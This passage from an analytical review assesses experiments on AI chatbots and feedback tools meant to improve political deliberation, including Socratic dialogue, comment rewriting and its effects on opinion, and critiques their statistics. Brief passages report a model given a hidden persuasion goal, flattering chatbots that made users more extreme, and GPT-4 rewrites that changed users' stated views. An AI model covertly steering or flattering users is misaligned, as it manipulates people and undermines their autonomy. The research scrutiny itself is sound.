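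Li and colleagues think the conditions then converged because ten minutes of discussion with real opponents gave the other participants what the chatbot's users already had. The results only weakly support this. The advantage in understanding was no longer statistically significant, but it had shrunk only slightly. The estimates for empathy held steady or rose, and the confidence intervals widened. These results fit a small effect that lasted through the discussion about as well as one that faded.

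These are also self-reports, and a person who has just spent seven minutes on the other side's arguments may feel well informed about them without being able to state them accurately.

### What writing alone did

People who wrote alone rated their understanding of the policy 0.30 points lower than people who had watched the video (d = −0.20), and the gap persisted after the discussion. Chatbot users showed no such drop. To find out why, Li and colleagues searched the reflections for admissions of ignorance, which appeared in 41.7 percent of the written answers and 21.5 percent of the chatbot conversations. Everyone who did the writing task was asked what they did not know, while the chatbot raised the question only when it seemed useful.

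The whole drop came from people who admitted a gap. They rated themselves about 4.2 on average in both conditions, compared with 4.91 among the video watchers and about 5 among people who admitted no gap. This intellectual humility did not lead to better arguments. People who admitted a gap scored slightly lower on justification, perhaps because they knew less to begin with.

The argumentative theory would predict the slight hardening of positions after writing alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot avoids this hardening, since its users did not become significantly more extreme. But its users fell about midway between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from the writers (p = 0.29), so it is unclear whether the chatbot prevents hardening or only causes less of it than writing does. After the discussion, extremity was nearly identical in all three conditions.

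### When opinions changed

The chatbot's users were the most likely to change their minds before the discussion began.

| Change in position | AI reflection | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a different rating after the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change after the seven minutes, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
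| Average change from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video column serves as a baseline. About one person in six changed their answer after watching a video unrelated to the policy, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. About 30 percent of people changed their rating after the conversation, so the conversation itself accounts for a change in roughly 13 percent of its users. Li and colleagues also report effect sizes for the average changes, but they seem to have swapped two of them, since the larger d is given for the smaller gap.

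The chatbot's users had moved more before the discussion, but the video watchers moved more during it, by an average of 0.70 points compared with 0.55. By the end, total movement was about the same in every group. The chatbot appears to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

Some of the early movement may have come more from information than from reflection. The chatbot suggested a search to 53 people, and 22 of them reported looking something up. Chatbot users who searched changed their positions by 0.76 points during the reflection stage, more than people moved in the discussion. But this group was small, and because its members chose to search, they may have been more ready to change their minds from the start. As with the Australian citizens' jury, the effects of learning and reflecting are hard to separate. The survey question about searching covered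 other AI systems as well as search engines, so some participants may have consulted a chatbot that had no instructions to stay neutral.

Discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme group members in every condition, by 0.56 points in the AI groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people for deeper consensus, but they report no test of whether these three reductions differ.

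People in one-sided groups became more extreme as they talked. Their average distance from the midpoint (at most 3) rose from 2.08 to 2.39, while in two-sided groups it hardly changed. The rise was smallest among the chatbot's users, but the difference was not significant, so it is unclear whether a reflective conversation beforehand protected people from the effect of talking only to those who agreed with them.

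### Why equal movement does not rule out steering

Li and colleagues infer from the similar totals that the chatbot did not systematically steer its users. This does not follow, because the totals measure only how far people moved, not the direction. Suppose two sets of ten people all start at 5 on free buses. In the chatbot set, all ten move to 4. In the video set, five move to 4 and five move to 6. The totals match because everyone has moved by one point, but only the chatbot set has shifted against free buses overall.

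Li and colleagues also examined the direction of opinion change. Participants as a whole moved against facial recognition by 0.34 points and against the Medicaid requirement by 0.33, while their views on broadcasting barely changed. The direction did not differ between conditions. This is better evidence, but it compares only the first answer with the last. By then everyone had spent ten minutes in discussion with two other people, who could have weakened or corrected the chatbot's influence. Someone who used the same chatbot at home, without a discussion afterwards, would not get that correction. Li and colleagues do not report the direction of change immediately after the reflection, when any influence from the chatbot should be easiest to see.

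Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. To rule out steering, researchers would have to decide how large a push would matter, say a fifth of a point, and then show that the confidence interval excludes an effect that large. Li and colleagues report no test of this kind. Most users rated the chatbot as neutral, but users are likely to miss subtle steering.

The result applies to one model with one set of instructions on three topics. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and gave Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model, a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. It could change both beliefs and behaviour. A chatbot with a hidden goal and a neutral one may look much alike to users, who cannot see the instructions. Li and colleagues accept that even a carefully neutral AI could steer opinion by accident, and call for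 open prompts and further audits.

### The same model as guide and judge

The model that ran the chatbot, gemma-4-31b-it, also scored the discussions, so the scores could be biased towards the chatbot's own style.

Models often favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark answers against checklists. On a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. Gemma 3 27B, an older relative of the model that Li and colleagues used, showed far less bias, with ratios of 1.03 to 1.10 across three tests. However, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and found that each family's judges gave extra support to answers from their own family, with the largest effect, 8.4 percentage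 points, for Gemma 2. Much of this favouritism was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

Style seems to be an important part of why models prefer their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list. The sets had no prose style to recognise, and the models' preference for their own disappeared when they did not know who had picked them.

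In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people wrote every message that the model scored, so self-preference could bias the scores only if users picked up the chatbot's way of writing and used it in the group chat. Seven minutes might be long enough to pick up a phrase or a way of setting out a trade-off. None of the studies of self-preference tested this indirect effect. Any resulting bias is probably small, but it could still matter because the gain is also small.

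In one of two checks, Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore all 10,486 messages. Its group scores correlated with the original ones at 0.88. Even with this high correlation, the two sets of scores could differ on how the AI groups compare with the video groups, because that difference makes up only about 2 percent of the variation in group scores. Repeating the main comparison with Gemini's scores would test this, but Li and colleagues report only how well the models agreed. Both models are also from Google, so they may share some preferences.

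In the other check, three Prolific workers scored each of 108 messages, spread evenly over the topics and conditions. The correlation of 0.70 mentioned earlier comes from the 89 messages that both the workers and the model marked as relevant. On those messages, the total scores were within one point of each other only 48 percent of the time. One point is large compared with the effect of 0.23 points, although random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of messages. The correlations were 0.74 for justification, 0.63 for consensus-building and 0.49 for counterarguments, the categories that supplied most of the gain. The check makes it unlikely that the model was scoring something unrelated to discussion quality. But with 36 messages from each condition, it is far too small to show whether human judges would also have preferred the AI groups.

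### Whole groups in a single session

The experiment cannot show which part of the conversation helped. Unlike the writing task, the chatbot replied to what people wrote, offered opposing considerations, sometimes sent them to search, and summed up their views at the end. Testing a version that only asked questions, or one that only summarised, would help separate these explanations.

All three members of each group had the same preparation. On a real forum, most people would skip a seven-minute exercise, so a prepared participant would usually be talking to unprepared ones. That person might raise the standard for everybody, or give up when nobody answers their objections. Li and colleagues recognise this and propose experiments with groups that mix prepared and unprepared people. They also suggest that 30 seconds of reflection before posting on Reddit or X might interrupt angry replies,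 but they tested a much longer conversation with paid participants.

Participants took the final survey immediately after the ten-minute chat, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot's users still felt they understood their opponents a day later, or whether they would argue better in a later discussion without seven minutes of help beforehand.

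## Socratic dialogue on a deliberation platform

*Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025), a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments in which about 5,000 people considered contentious American policies, some after talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasons. Enríquez followed participants for a month. People with extreme positions moved towards the middle, but Enríquez does not attribute this to better arguments.

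Both experiments ran on deliberation.io, an open-source platform that researchers at Stanford and MIT began developing in 2024. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes modules that an organiser can combine without writing code. One collects comments, one lets people vote on them, one shows the spread of opinion among participants, and one runs the Socratic dialogue. Participants cannot reply to each other directly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) defends this restriction by arguing that replies encourage hostile exchanges. Because participants could not reply to each other, the experiments tested how the chatbot affected people working alone, not how they behaved in a live discussion afterwards.

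### Four comparison groups and a bonus

In February 2025, Braley and colleagues ran the first experiment in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), on whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy firearms. They registered a plan for 1,500 participants, with 300 in each of five conditions.

| Condition | What participants did | Explanation it helps to rule out |
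|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open-ended questions about their argument | None (this is the tool under test) |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI | Any reflection has the same effect |
| Emotion regulation | Talked to an AI about their feelings on the issue and practised managing them | The chatbot works by calming people down |
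| Grammar correction | Had an AI improve their wording but not their reasoning | Any contact with an AI, or clearer prose, has the same effect |
| Waiting | Watched a page load for two minutes | Opinions soften with time |

The wait lasted two minutes because that was the average time for the paragraph or the dialogue. The Socratic conversation was much shorter than the seven minutes Li and colleagues allowed.

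Emotion regulation is an especially useful control because it also involves a personal conversation with an AI about the issue. The reflective paragraph is a weaker control because writers were asked only to support their view, while the chatbot could also ask about weaknesses. A difference between these two conditions might therefore come from the questions rather than the conversation.

Braley and colleagues also varied the pay. A third of participants received only the $2.50 base payment. Another third could earn an extra dollar if their argument ranked in the top quarter for thoughtfulness, and the rest could earn a 10 percent chance of winning $10. If people argue badly mainly because they don't try, a small bonus might improve their arguments as much as a chatbot would. But the bonuses make the experiment less like a real forum, where nobody pays for good arguments. They may have raised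 effort in every condition and left the chatbot with less to improve.

### Extreme positions softened

People with extreme positions on guns moderated their views more after the Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction. The abstract of *Beyond argumentation* gives the direction of the results but not their size, and it does not mention the bonuses.

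This outcome fits poorly with Fernbach's account of reflection. Enríquez says the dialogue prompts people to argue for their own position, which resembles the task that Fernbach and colleagues contrasted with explaining a policy. Mercier and Sperber would expect the same task to harden people's views. But people who wrote a supporting paragraph alone moderated less than those in the dialogue, so listing reasons is unlikely to explain the softening. Having to answer follow-up questions may have mattered more, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would suggest.

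The abstract does not report how the Socratic group compared with the waiting group, which would be the simplest baseline. Writing in support of a view may harden it slightly, and polishing the wording of an argument could make its author more attached to it. Part of the gap between conditions might therefore come from hardening in the control groups rather than moderation in the Socratic group. The comparison with emotion regulation makes this less likely, since talking about one's feelings is not an obvious way to entrench a position.

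It is also unclear whether people on both sides moved towards the middle. Pei and colleagues plot the change on an axis that runs from majority to minority views. Suppose eight people start at −4 on the experiment's slider, which runs from −5 to +5, and two start at +4. If everyone moves one point towards +5, the eight finish at −3 and the two at +5. Everyone has shifted towards the minority's side, but the average distance from the middle has fallen from 4 to 3.4, which looks like moderation.

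### Abortion, handguns and voter ID

The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and compared the Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. The team added a plan for 4,000 people, 2,000 in each condition, on 1 August 2025, according to the change history at the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register experiments. With the 1,500 planned for the gun experiment, the planned total was 5,500, somewhat more than the 5,000 that Enríquez reports.

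Participants who began with extreme positions again moderated more with the Socratic chatbot than in the grammar group. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time, but this doesn't explain the difference because it would happen in both groups. With only one comparison group, however, the experiment cannot separate the effect of Socratic questions from that of any other conversation about the issue. An emotion-regulation group would have helped here as well.

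Along with the changes on the slider, participants with extreme starting positions donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The researchers had placed the comments on the platform in advance, and the plan allowed each person up to nine votes. Votes and donations are useful measures because moving a slider requires no sacrifice and participants may guess which way the researchers want it to go. However, voting requires little more, and Braley and colleagues registered the donation measure as a yes-or-no willingness to give, so it is better evidence of goodwill towards the other side than of how much people would sacrifice for it.

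Views moderated most on abortion, the issue on which Democrats and Republicans agreed most at the start. Perhaps a chatbot can more easily lead people to a compromise when many of them are already close to one. Three issues are too few to establish this, since abortion differs from handguns and voter ID in many other ways.

The effects were concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their position, rarely interacted with supporters of the other party, and were highly susceptible to "elite cues", meaning signals from politicians and other prominent figures about what to think. The chatbot may affect people with little contact across party lines because it prompts them to think about views they seldom hear. Susceptibility to elite cues is harder to interpret. People who took their position from a politician may never have examined it, so a few questions could be enough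 to make them doubt it, and the chatbot would then be making them more independent. But they may also readily follow any source that seems authoritative, including an AI, in which case they would be deferring to the chatbot instead of the politician.

### Did the arguments improve?

Braley and colleagues registered two primary outcomes. The first was the thoughtfulness of each participant's main comment, which human coders and language models would rate for clarity, coherence and depth, for a total of 0 to 6. The team calculated that the gun experiment could detect a difference of 0.3 to 0.55 points, or about 0.13 to 0.24 standard deviations, so it had a good chance of finding a fairly small improvement.

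The team's accounts of changes in thoughtfulness are hard to reconcile. In May 2025, Pei and colleagues reported that Socratic dialogue had "substantial and economically meaningful effects" on both positions and thoughtfulness scores. They do not name the experiment, but its conditions match those of the gun experiment. When Enríquez released the working paper that October, its abstract attributed the moderation to greater consideration of alternative perspectives, "rather than improved argument quality." Enríquez and colleagues repeated this explanation in 2026.

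Both accounts could be true, because Enríquez is explaining why positions moderated. The chatbot might have improved some people's comments while moderating other people's positions. The accounts also rely on different texts, since the thoughtfulness score applies to the comment a participant wrote for the platform, while Enríquez analysed transcripts of the conversations.

The definition of thoughtfulness also seems to have changed. Pei and colleagues plot a score that adds diversity to clarity, coherence and depth. Braley and colleagues had registered diversity of perspectives as a secondary outcome, with measures such as the share of different words in a text. A comment that mentions more viewpoints can therefore score higher without being any clearer or deeper. Separate results for the four components would show how much of the improvement came from diversity. Without them, it is too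 strong to claim either that the chatbot improved people's reasoning or that it moderated people without improving their arguments.

The DeepMind experiment did find better discussion, but some of the apparent conflict comes from how the two experiments classify the same behavior. Joan earned DQI points for acknowledging Omar's argument. Doing so does not directly raise scores for clarity, coherence or depth, and Enríquez treats considering other perspectives as an alternative to argument quality. The same sentence could therefore count as a better argument in one experiment and as perspective-taking in the other. The settings also differ, since Li and colleagues scored people who were answering live opponents, while participants on deliberation.io had nobody to answer.

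The evidence for perspective-taking as the mechanism also has a weakness, because the chatbot's questions prompt people to mention other perspectives. If a chatbot asks Joan how a bus driver might feel about free fares, her answer will almost certainly mention the driver. Her transcript will then contain more perspectives than that of someone whose AI corrected punctuation, whether or not thinking about the driver affected her position. Even if people who mention more perspectives also moderate their positions more, this would not show that perspective-taking caused the change, because people who are already open to compromise may find it easier to imagine the other side. A better test would randomly assign people to a Socratic chatbot that asks about opponents or to one that asks only about the user's own reasoning.

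Enríquez and colleagues suggest that encouraging "epistemic humility" may matter more than supplying better arguments. This is plausible, but the public registration lists no measure of humility among the outcomes. The listed outcomes include two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test (a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers), ratings of emotion, and counts of votes and edits.

### The dates of the registration

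Preregistration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results. Enríquez describes both experiments as preregistered. The team submitted the entry for the gun experiment on 26 February 2025, and the registry published it two days later, but the entry lists the intervention as running from 6 to 28 February. If these dates are right, the experiment had been running for almost three weeks before the team registered it.

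There may be an innocent explanation, because the listed dates may only have been planned, or the team may have spent the first weeks on testing. The team does not seem to have kept the entry fully up to date, since the August revision added a second experiment but left 28 February as the end of the intervention. A detailed analysis plan with an earlier date would resolve the question, but the public has to request access to the plan.

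The timing matters more than usual here because the public entry leaves some room to choose how the outcome is measured. Braley and colleagues describe the outcome for positions as movement from an extreme towards the middle, but then define it as the absolute change on the slider, which would also count movement towards an extreme. Their sample-size calculation uses a third, yes-or-no measure. None of this shows that the team picked whichever version worked best. They also found moderation again in a second experiment, which is somewhat reassuring because they registered that experiment later, when they already knew what they were looking for.

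### A month later

A follow-up after one month found mixed results on whether the effects lasted, and minimal spillover to issues that participants had not discussed with the chatbot. If discussing abortion softened someone's position on it, for example, their position on handguns changed little.

The chatbot's effect did not carry over to other issues, which suggests that people thought differently about one policy but did not become more open-minded in general. That isn't surprising after a conversation of a few minutes, but it means that a city that consulted residents on buses in March and housing in June would probably need to run the dialogue both times.

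The same pattern would appear if the chatbot had persuaded people instead of helping them reflect, because an argument about abortion has little bearing on handguns. Enríquez and colleagues say the dialogue introduced no outside information, but a question can suggest an argument without stating it. For example, asking whether a woman whose life is in danger should be able to have an abortion draws attention to a strong objection to a total ban. Comparing the questions the chatbot asked each side would help show whether it gave both sides equally difficult cases.

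Participants felt about equally in control of their views in every condition. Enríquez and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot preserved their autonomy. It suggests that people did not find the questions pushy, which affects whether they would use the tool again. But it is weak evidence that the chatbot did not influence them, because people are poor judges of bias in an AI. Enríquez and colleagues themselves describe experiments in which chatbots that flattered users' opinions made the users more extreme and more certain. Users saw those chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased, although both were equally slanted.

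### A task with right answers

A change of position on abortion or guns does not by itself show that someone reasoned better, because there is no agreed correct position to compare it with. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) tested a Socratic chatbot on data annotation, which is labelling examples for AI systems. The two tasks were identifying the relationship that a sentence expresses, which had known answers, and detecting sarcasm, which was more open to interpretation. The chatbot asked annotators to explain and defend their labels, which they could then change.

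Khadar and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which annotators discussed their disagreements with each other in real time. Some participants in that study took as long as four hours to get through ten examples. On the relationship task, annotators who had talked to the chatbot gave the right answer 64.79 percent of the time, compared with 48.86 percent after the human discussions. They were also more likely to change their labels. There was no such difference on the sarcasm task.

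This suggests that Socratic questions can lead people to better answers, not only different ones. But Khadar and colleagues compared their participants with people from another study, so they did not randomly assign who talked to the chatbot. Some of the gap in final accuracy could reflect differences between the two groups of annotators, including their accuracy before any discussion. People also probably give up a misreading of a sentence more easily than a political commitment.

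Of the people who used the chatbot, 28 percent also became more confident in their labels, whereas confidence did not change after the human discussions. The extra confidence may be justified for the relationship task, where the labels were more often right, but it is less clearly a benefit for sarcasm, where several readings may be reasonable. The chatbot also signalled to annotators when they had deliberated enough, which may have made some of them surer of their answers regardless of how well they had reasoned. On a political platform, such a signal could work against the humility that Enríquez and colleagues hope to encourage.

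### Use in Washington, D.C.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes Washington, DC, as the first American city to use deliberation.io, and says it has also worked with partners in Ghana. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the work began in March 2025 with online and in-person deliberations about AI in education. The team announced a partnership with the city's technology office on 1 July, and two weeks later the platform was part of a public listening session on how the government should use AI. The office's main conclusion was that people want AI to help them deal with the government. The team planned another pilot for October.

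These accounts describe the events and what residents wanted but don't include measurements of whether anyone's arguments or openness improved. The main conclusion also needs some caution because people who attend a session about AI and are willing to use an AI platform may like the technology more than their neighbours do. The most specific claim of success in The Stanford Daily is about a different module, in which an AI moderator writes consensus statements and questions for the next round of discussion. Jiaxin Pei, one of the platform's developers, said this could produce better results in large groups.

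Even surveying residents before and after such a session would not isolate the effect of the Socratic dialogue. If they answered Socratic questions, saw a chart of their neighbours' opinions and then voted on comments, any of these steps could have changed their minds. In a separate randomised experiment, Pei and colleagues found that simply showing people the spread of opinion increased agreement, across party lines, on protecting peaceful protest.

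Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far shows only that such tools can work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably wherever they are used. The next aim is a series of field experiments, according to *José Ramón Enríquez*, a Stanford Impact Labs profile for a 2025–26 fellowship. One such experiment could test the Socratic module by giving it to a random half of a city's participants and keeping the rest of the process the same for everyone.

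## Feedback on a comment before it is posted

Researchers can evaluate a tool that criticises drafts by comparing what people wrote before and after the feedback. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) did this with fact-checking notes like those on the social network X, where users add context to misleading posts. X gives priority to notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, so a good note has to persuade readers on both sides.

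### Arguing with fact-checkers

Mohammadi and Yasseri had 893 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each write a note of up to 280 characters on one of 40 political posts. GPT-4 then responded in one of three ways. Argumentative feedback took the opposite side from the note, supportive feedback added arguments in its favour, and neutral feedback only rephrased it. Participants had seven minutes to revise. About half were told that the feedback came from a human expert, but this did not significantly change how closely their final notes resembled the feedback.

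Another 1,354 people rated the first and final versions for helpfulness from 0 to 10, with at least three Democrats and three Republicans rating each note. A note counted as improved if its score rose by more than 10 percent and as worse if it fell by more than 10 percent.

Argumentative feedback produced the worst results on average, although according to the abstract it produced the largest gains. The table gives the odds of a better outcome relative to neutral rephrasing, converted from the logarithms that Mohammadi and Yasseri report. A figure below 1 means the feedback did worse than rephrasing, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

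| Feedback | Democratic raters | Republican raters |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | 0.53* | 0.72* |
| Supportive | 1.08 | 0.76 |

The claim about gains comes from a second analysis, which accounts for how similar each final note was to the feedback. Notes that resembled the feedback more had usually improved more, and this relationship was steepest for argumentative feedback. But the steeper slope doesn't mean that argumentative feedback led to better notes than neutral feedback did. Even at a similarity of 0.9, well above the average of about 0.77 for argumentative feedback, the published coefficients imply that Democrats were somewhat less likely to see an improvement in a note written after argumentative feedback than in an equally similar one written after neutral feedback. Republicans were slightly more likely to see one. The differences in slope could also easily be due to chance (p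 = 0.53 and 0.17).

Similarity to the feedback is a doubtful measure of whether someone used it. Neutral feedback restates the person's own note, so someone who ignores it and changes nothing will still score high. Someone who answers an objection in their own words may score lower than someone who copies it.

There may be a more serious problem with the scoring. Mohammadi and Yasseri first converted each rating into its distance from that rater's average for the post, so a below-average note has a negative score. They then define improvement as:

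improvement = (final score − initial score) / initial score

A note whose score rises from −0.5 to 0.5 has improved, but the formula gives 1 / −0.5 = −2, a decline of 200 percent. Applied as written, the formula would reverse the result for notes that started below average. The analysis code may correct for this, and somebody could check because the data are public. Until somebody does, none of the comparisons between kinds of feedback is very secure.

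If argumentative feedback really did do worst, its form may explain why. GPT-4 wrote its feedback as a 280-character note. People who got neutral or supportive feedback could submit it almost unchanged, but people who got argumentative feedback had to answer it or change sides. The argumentative feedback also opposed every note, including accurate ones, and the raters judged helpfulness, not accuracy. A writer who weakened a true note in response to a bad objection might have gained points for balance. Because everyone got feedback, the experiment can't show whether any of it was better than giving people seven minutes to reread their notes.

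### Better thinking or adopted suggestions?

In one published example, the writer kept their position but took some phrasing from the argumentative feedback, and the note's ratings went up. The ratings may have risen because the writer thought about the objection, or simply because GPT-4 wrote better sentences.

Suppose Joan reads in a tool's feedback that the fare money could restore evening bus services. She might add, "Evening buses are no use to people who can't afford to get on them," or "Evening services are also an important consideration." Only the first reply answers the objection, but a scorer could give her credit for acknowledging a counterargument in either case.

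Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, came closer to separating people's own thinking from arguments borrowed from an AI, because they varied when people could use it and checked which arguments it had given them. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's proposal for dealing with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for dropping lawsuits against it. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. The AI was a general chatbot that answered questions about the documents, not a critic. Some had it for the first third of the task, some for the last third, some throughout and some never. Half had ten minutes for the task and half had thirty.

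A language model scored the essays, adding a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and deducting points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. Its scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's scores for a sample of 100 participants. Zhi and colleagues also measured myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the proposal.

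| AI access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Myside bias, 10 min | Myside bias, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.13 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.63 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.03 | 3.42 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.49 | 4.41 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had the AI from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end, though not significantly better than those who had no AI. With thirty minutes the order reversed, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The evidence for the reversal is a highly significant interaction between when people got the AI and how long they had (p < 0.001).

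The best time to provide AI probably depends on what it replaces. People with ten minutes can't read seven documents carefully, so an early summary gives them information they would otherwise miss. Those who get access only for the last three minutes or so have little time to use it, and 38 percent of them reported using it hardly or not at all. People with thirty minutes can read the documents themselves, so an early summary replaces reading they would have done. Those with constant access opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without AI.

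The overlap between participants' arguments and the chatbot's fits this explanation. At most 15 percent of any group pasted in the chatbot's text, but participants may still have relied on its ideas. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not given the writer. People who started without the chatbot produced about two more of these arguments with thirty minutes than with ten. For people who had it from the start, the extra twenty minutes added almost none (0.28 for early access and 0.07 for constant access).

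Part of this difference may come from how arguments were counted. An argument didn't count as a person's own if the chatbot had mentioned it, and the chatbot mentioned more arguments the longer people talked to it. With constant access, it mentioned 3.52 valid arguments in ten minutes and 6.73 in thirty. People can also reach the same argument as the chatbot by reading the same document. The memory test avoids both problems. After thirty minutes, people with constant access could summarise the equivalent of 2.03 of the seven documents, compared with 2.99 for people without AI, which suggests that those with constant access did engage less with the material.

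The results on myside bias show that late access to AI can help, but also that its effect is hard to interpret. People without AI wrote an average of 2.09 more arguments with thirty minutes than with ten, and the gap between the two sides was 1.92 wider. Nearly all the additional arguments went to one side, as Mercier and Sperber would expect of people reasoning alone. People who got the AI for the last ten minutes wrote about as many arguments but had significantly less myside bias.

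To see how this happened, Zhi and colleagues compared the essays before and after the AI became available. Eight of the 48 people in this group had first given only arguments against the proposal, then added about two in favour, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. One of them had already decided and wanted the chatbot to strengthen the essay. The chatbot listed "a clear end to ongoing obligations" as an advantage of the offer, and this person then added "a clear end to ongoing litigations" to the essay. The essay became more balanced, but that is weak evidence that the person's views did too.

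Feedback before posting resembles late access, because the user writes a draft first. That order may suit someone who spends half an hour on a response to a city consultation. Most online comments take much less time, and in the ten-minute condition, writers with late access had the lowest essay scores of all. A tool that raises one specific objection might still work when time is short, since the user wouldn't have to think of questions to ask it.

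### Nudges and counterarguments

Before language models could criticise a draft, designers tried to improve comments by changing the box people typed them in. Menon, Zhang and Perrault (2020), in *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, had 80 people in Singapore, nearly all students, reply to a post about immigration. They tested three changes in every combination. One was a progress bar that counted words up to 400. Another split the reply into separate boxes for position, explanation and evidence. The third asked people, before they started, whether they wanted the original poster to reply.

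People who had both the bar and the separate boxes gave nearly eight different arguments for and against immigration, while people with only one or neither gave about five. The question about replies backfired. Everyone who saw it said yes, but they wrote an average of 106 words, compared with 143 for those who didn't see it. Menon and colleagues suspect it made people afraid of being judged.

With only ten people in each combination, these results are fragile, and a comment can score well on a count of arguments just by listing them. But neither the bar nor the boxes supplied any arguments, so participants must have come up with the additional ones themselves. This makes the increase easier to interpret than an improvement after AI feedback. Yeo and colleagues (2024) later had language models generate prompts that encourage users to reflect, as Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note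 in *Supporting Online Discussions*.

*ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) took the opposite approach and gave people the counterarguments, displaying AI-written objections beside highlighted claims in an opinion article. The tool helps people read rather than comment, but it raises the same question about borrowing. In an experiment, 24 people read one article without help and another with the tool. After each article, they listed claims and counterarguments without looking back. With the tool, they listed at least twice as many claims, and between 60 and 250 percent more counterarguments, depending on the subject.

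The counterarguments also seemed better. Three experienced debaters each judged 48 pairs of counterarguments, with one from each condition in every pair. They agreed unanimously on 35 pairs, and in 71 percent of those they favoured the counterargument written after using the tool. That is about 25 pairs, or only about 52 percent of all 48.

The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. Everyone used the tool second, after practising the task once. They had also just read AI-written objections, so part of the gain could come from remembering them. Pitre and Luther report that users mostly added their own details instead of repeating the AI's points, but they give no measure of the overlap. Users also spent less than 10 percent of their time on the debating chatbot and the question-answering feature, the most demanding parts of the tool.

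### When the AI rewrites the comment

The most direct way to improve a draft is to have a model rewrite it. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025), 103 people in India and the United States responded to hostile Reddit threads about Islam and homosexuality. About half wrote alone. The others wrote a draft, had GPT-4 rewrite it to be more constructive, and could then accept, edit or reject the result.

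Other participants then compared pairs of comments and rated the co-written comment more constructive than the unaided one in 64 percent of pairs. Comments that GPT-4 wrote alone were rated more constructive than the unaided ones in 74 percent of pairs, and did not differ significantly from the co-written ones.

The rewriting made comments longer, more positive and less toxic. Shahid and colleagues also describe the new versions as more readable, but they seem to have read the SMOG index backwards. The index estimates how many years of education a reader needs, and the average rose from 5.85 to 14.79. If the scores are right, the comments went from a child's reading level to a university student's, although the index is unreliable for such short texts.

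In 12 cases, GPT-4's rewrite changed the opinion expressed in the comment, especially when the writer's view was not simply for or against. One Indian participant wanted to protect the rights of gay people but opposed same-sex marriage. The rewrite supported same-sex marriage, and the participant noticed the mistake. A Muslim participant accepted a more neutral version of a comment on Islamophobia, suspecting that their views might be "too biased" to meet the criteria. In that case, the tool may have discouraged a legitimate opinion, though it had not misinterpreted the comment.

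### What a tool with GPT-4's taste would teach

Shahid and colleagues also tested whether people and GPT-4 agree about what makes a comment constructive. They had GPT-4 write logical comments, which took a clear side and supported it step by step, and dialectical comments, which acknowledged contrasting views and looked for middle ground. When shown one of each, people chose the dialectical comment as more constructive 68 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 84 percent of the time.

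GPT-4's odds of preferring the dialectical comment were 2.46 times people's, at about 5.3 to 1 compared with about 2.1 to 1. Shahid and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 being 2.46 times more likely to prefer the comment, but its probability of doing so was only about 1.24 times people's. In explaining their choices, GPT-4 cited politeness and a balance of viewpoints more often than people did, while people most often cited solutions, followed by logic and facts.

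Imagine a feedback tool that revises drafts until GPT-4 approves of them. In this invented example, Joan gives it a blunt comment:

> "Make the buses free. A cleaner on the minimum wage can't afford a monthly pass, and the people who most need a discount never fill in the forms."

The tool suggests a more balanced version:

> "Free buses could help many residents, but others are understandably concerned about the cost. Perhaps the best approach would balance affordability with financial responsibility."

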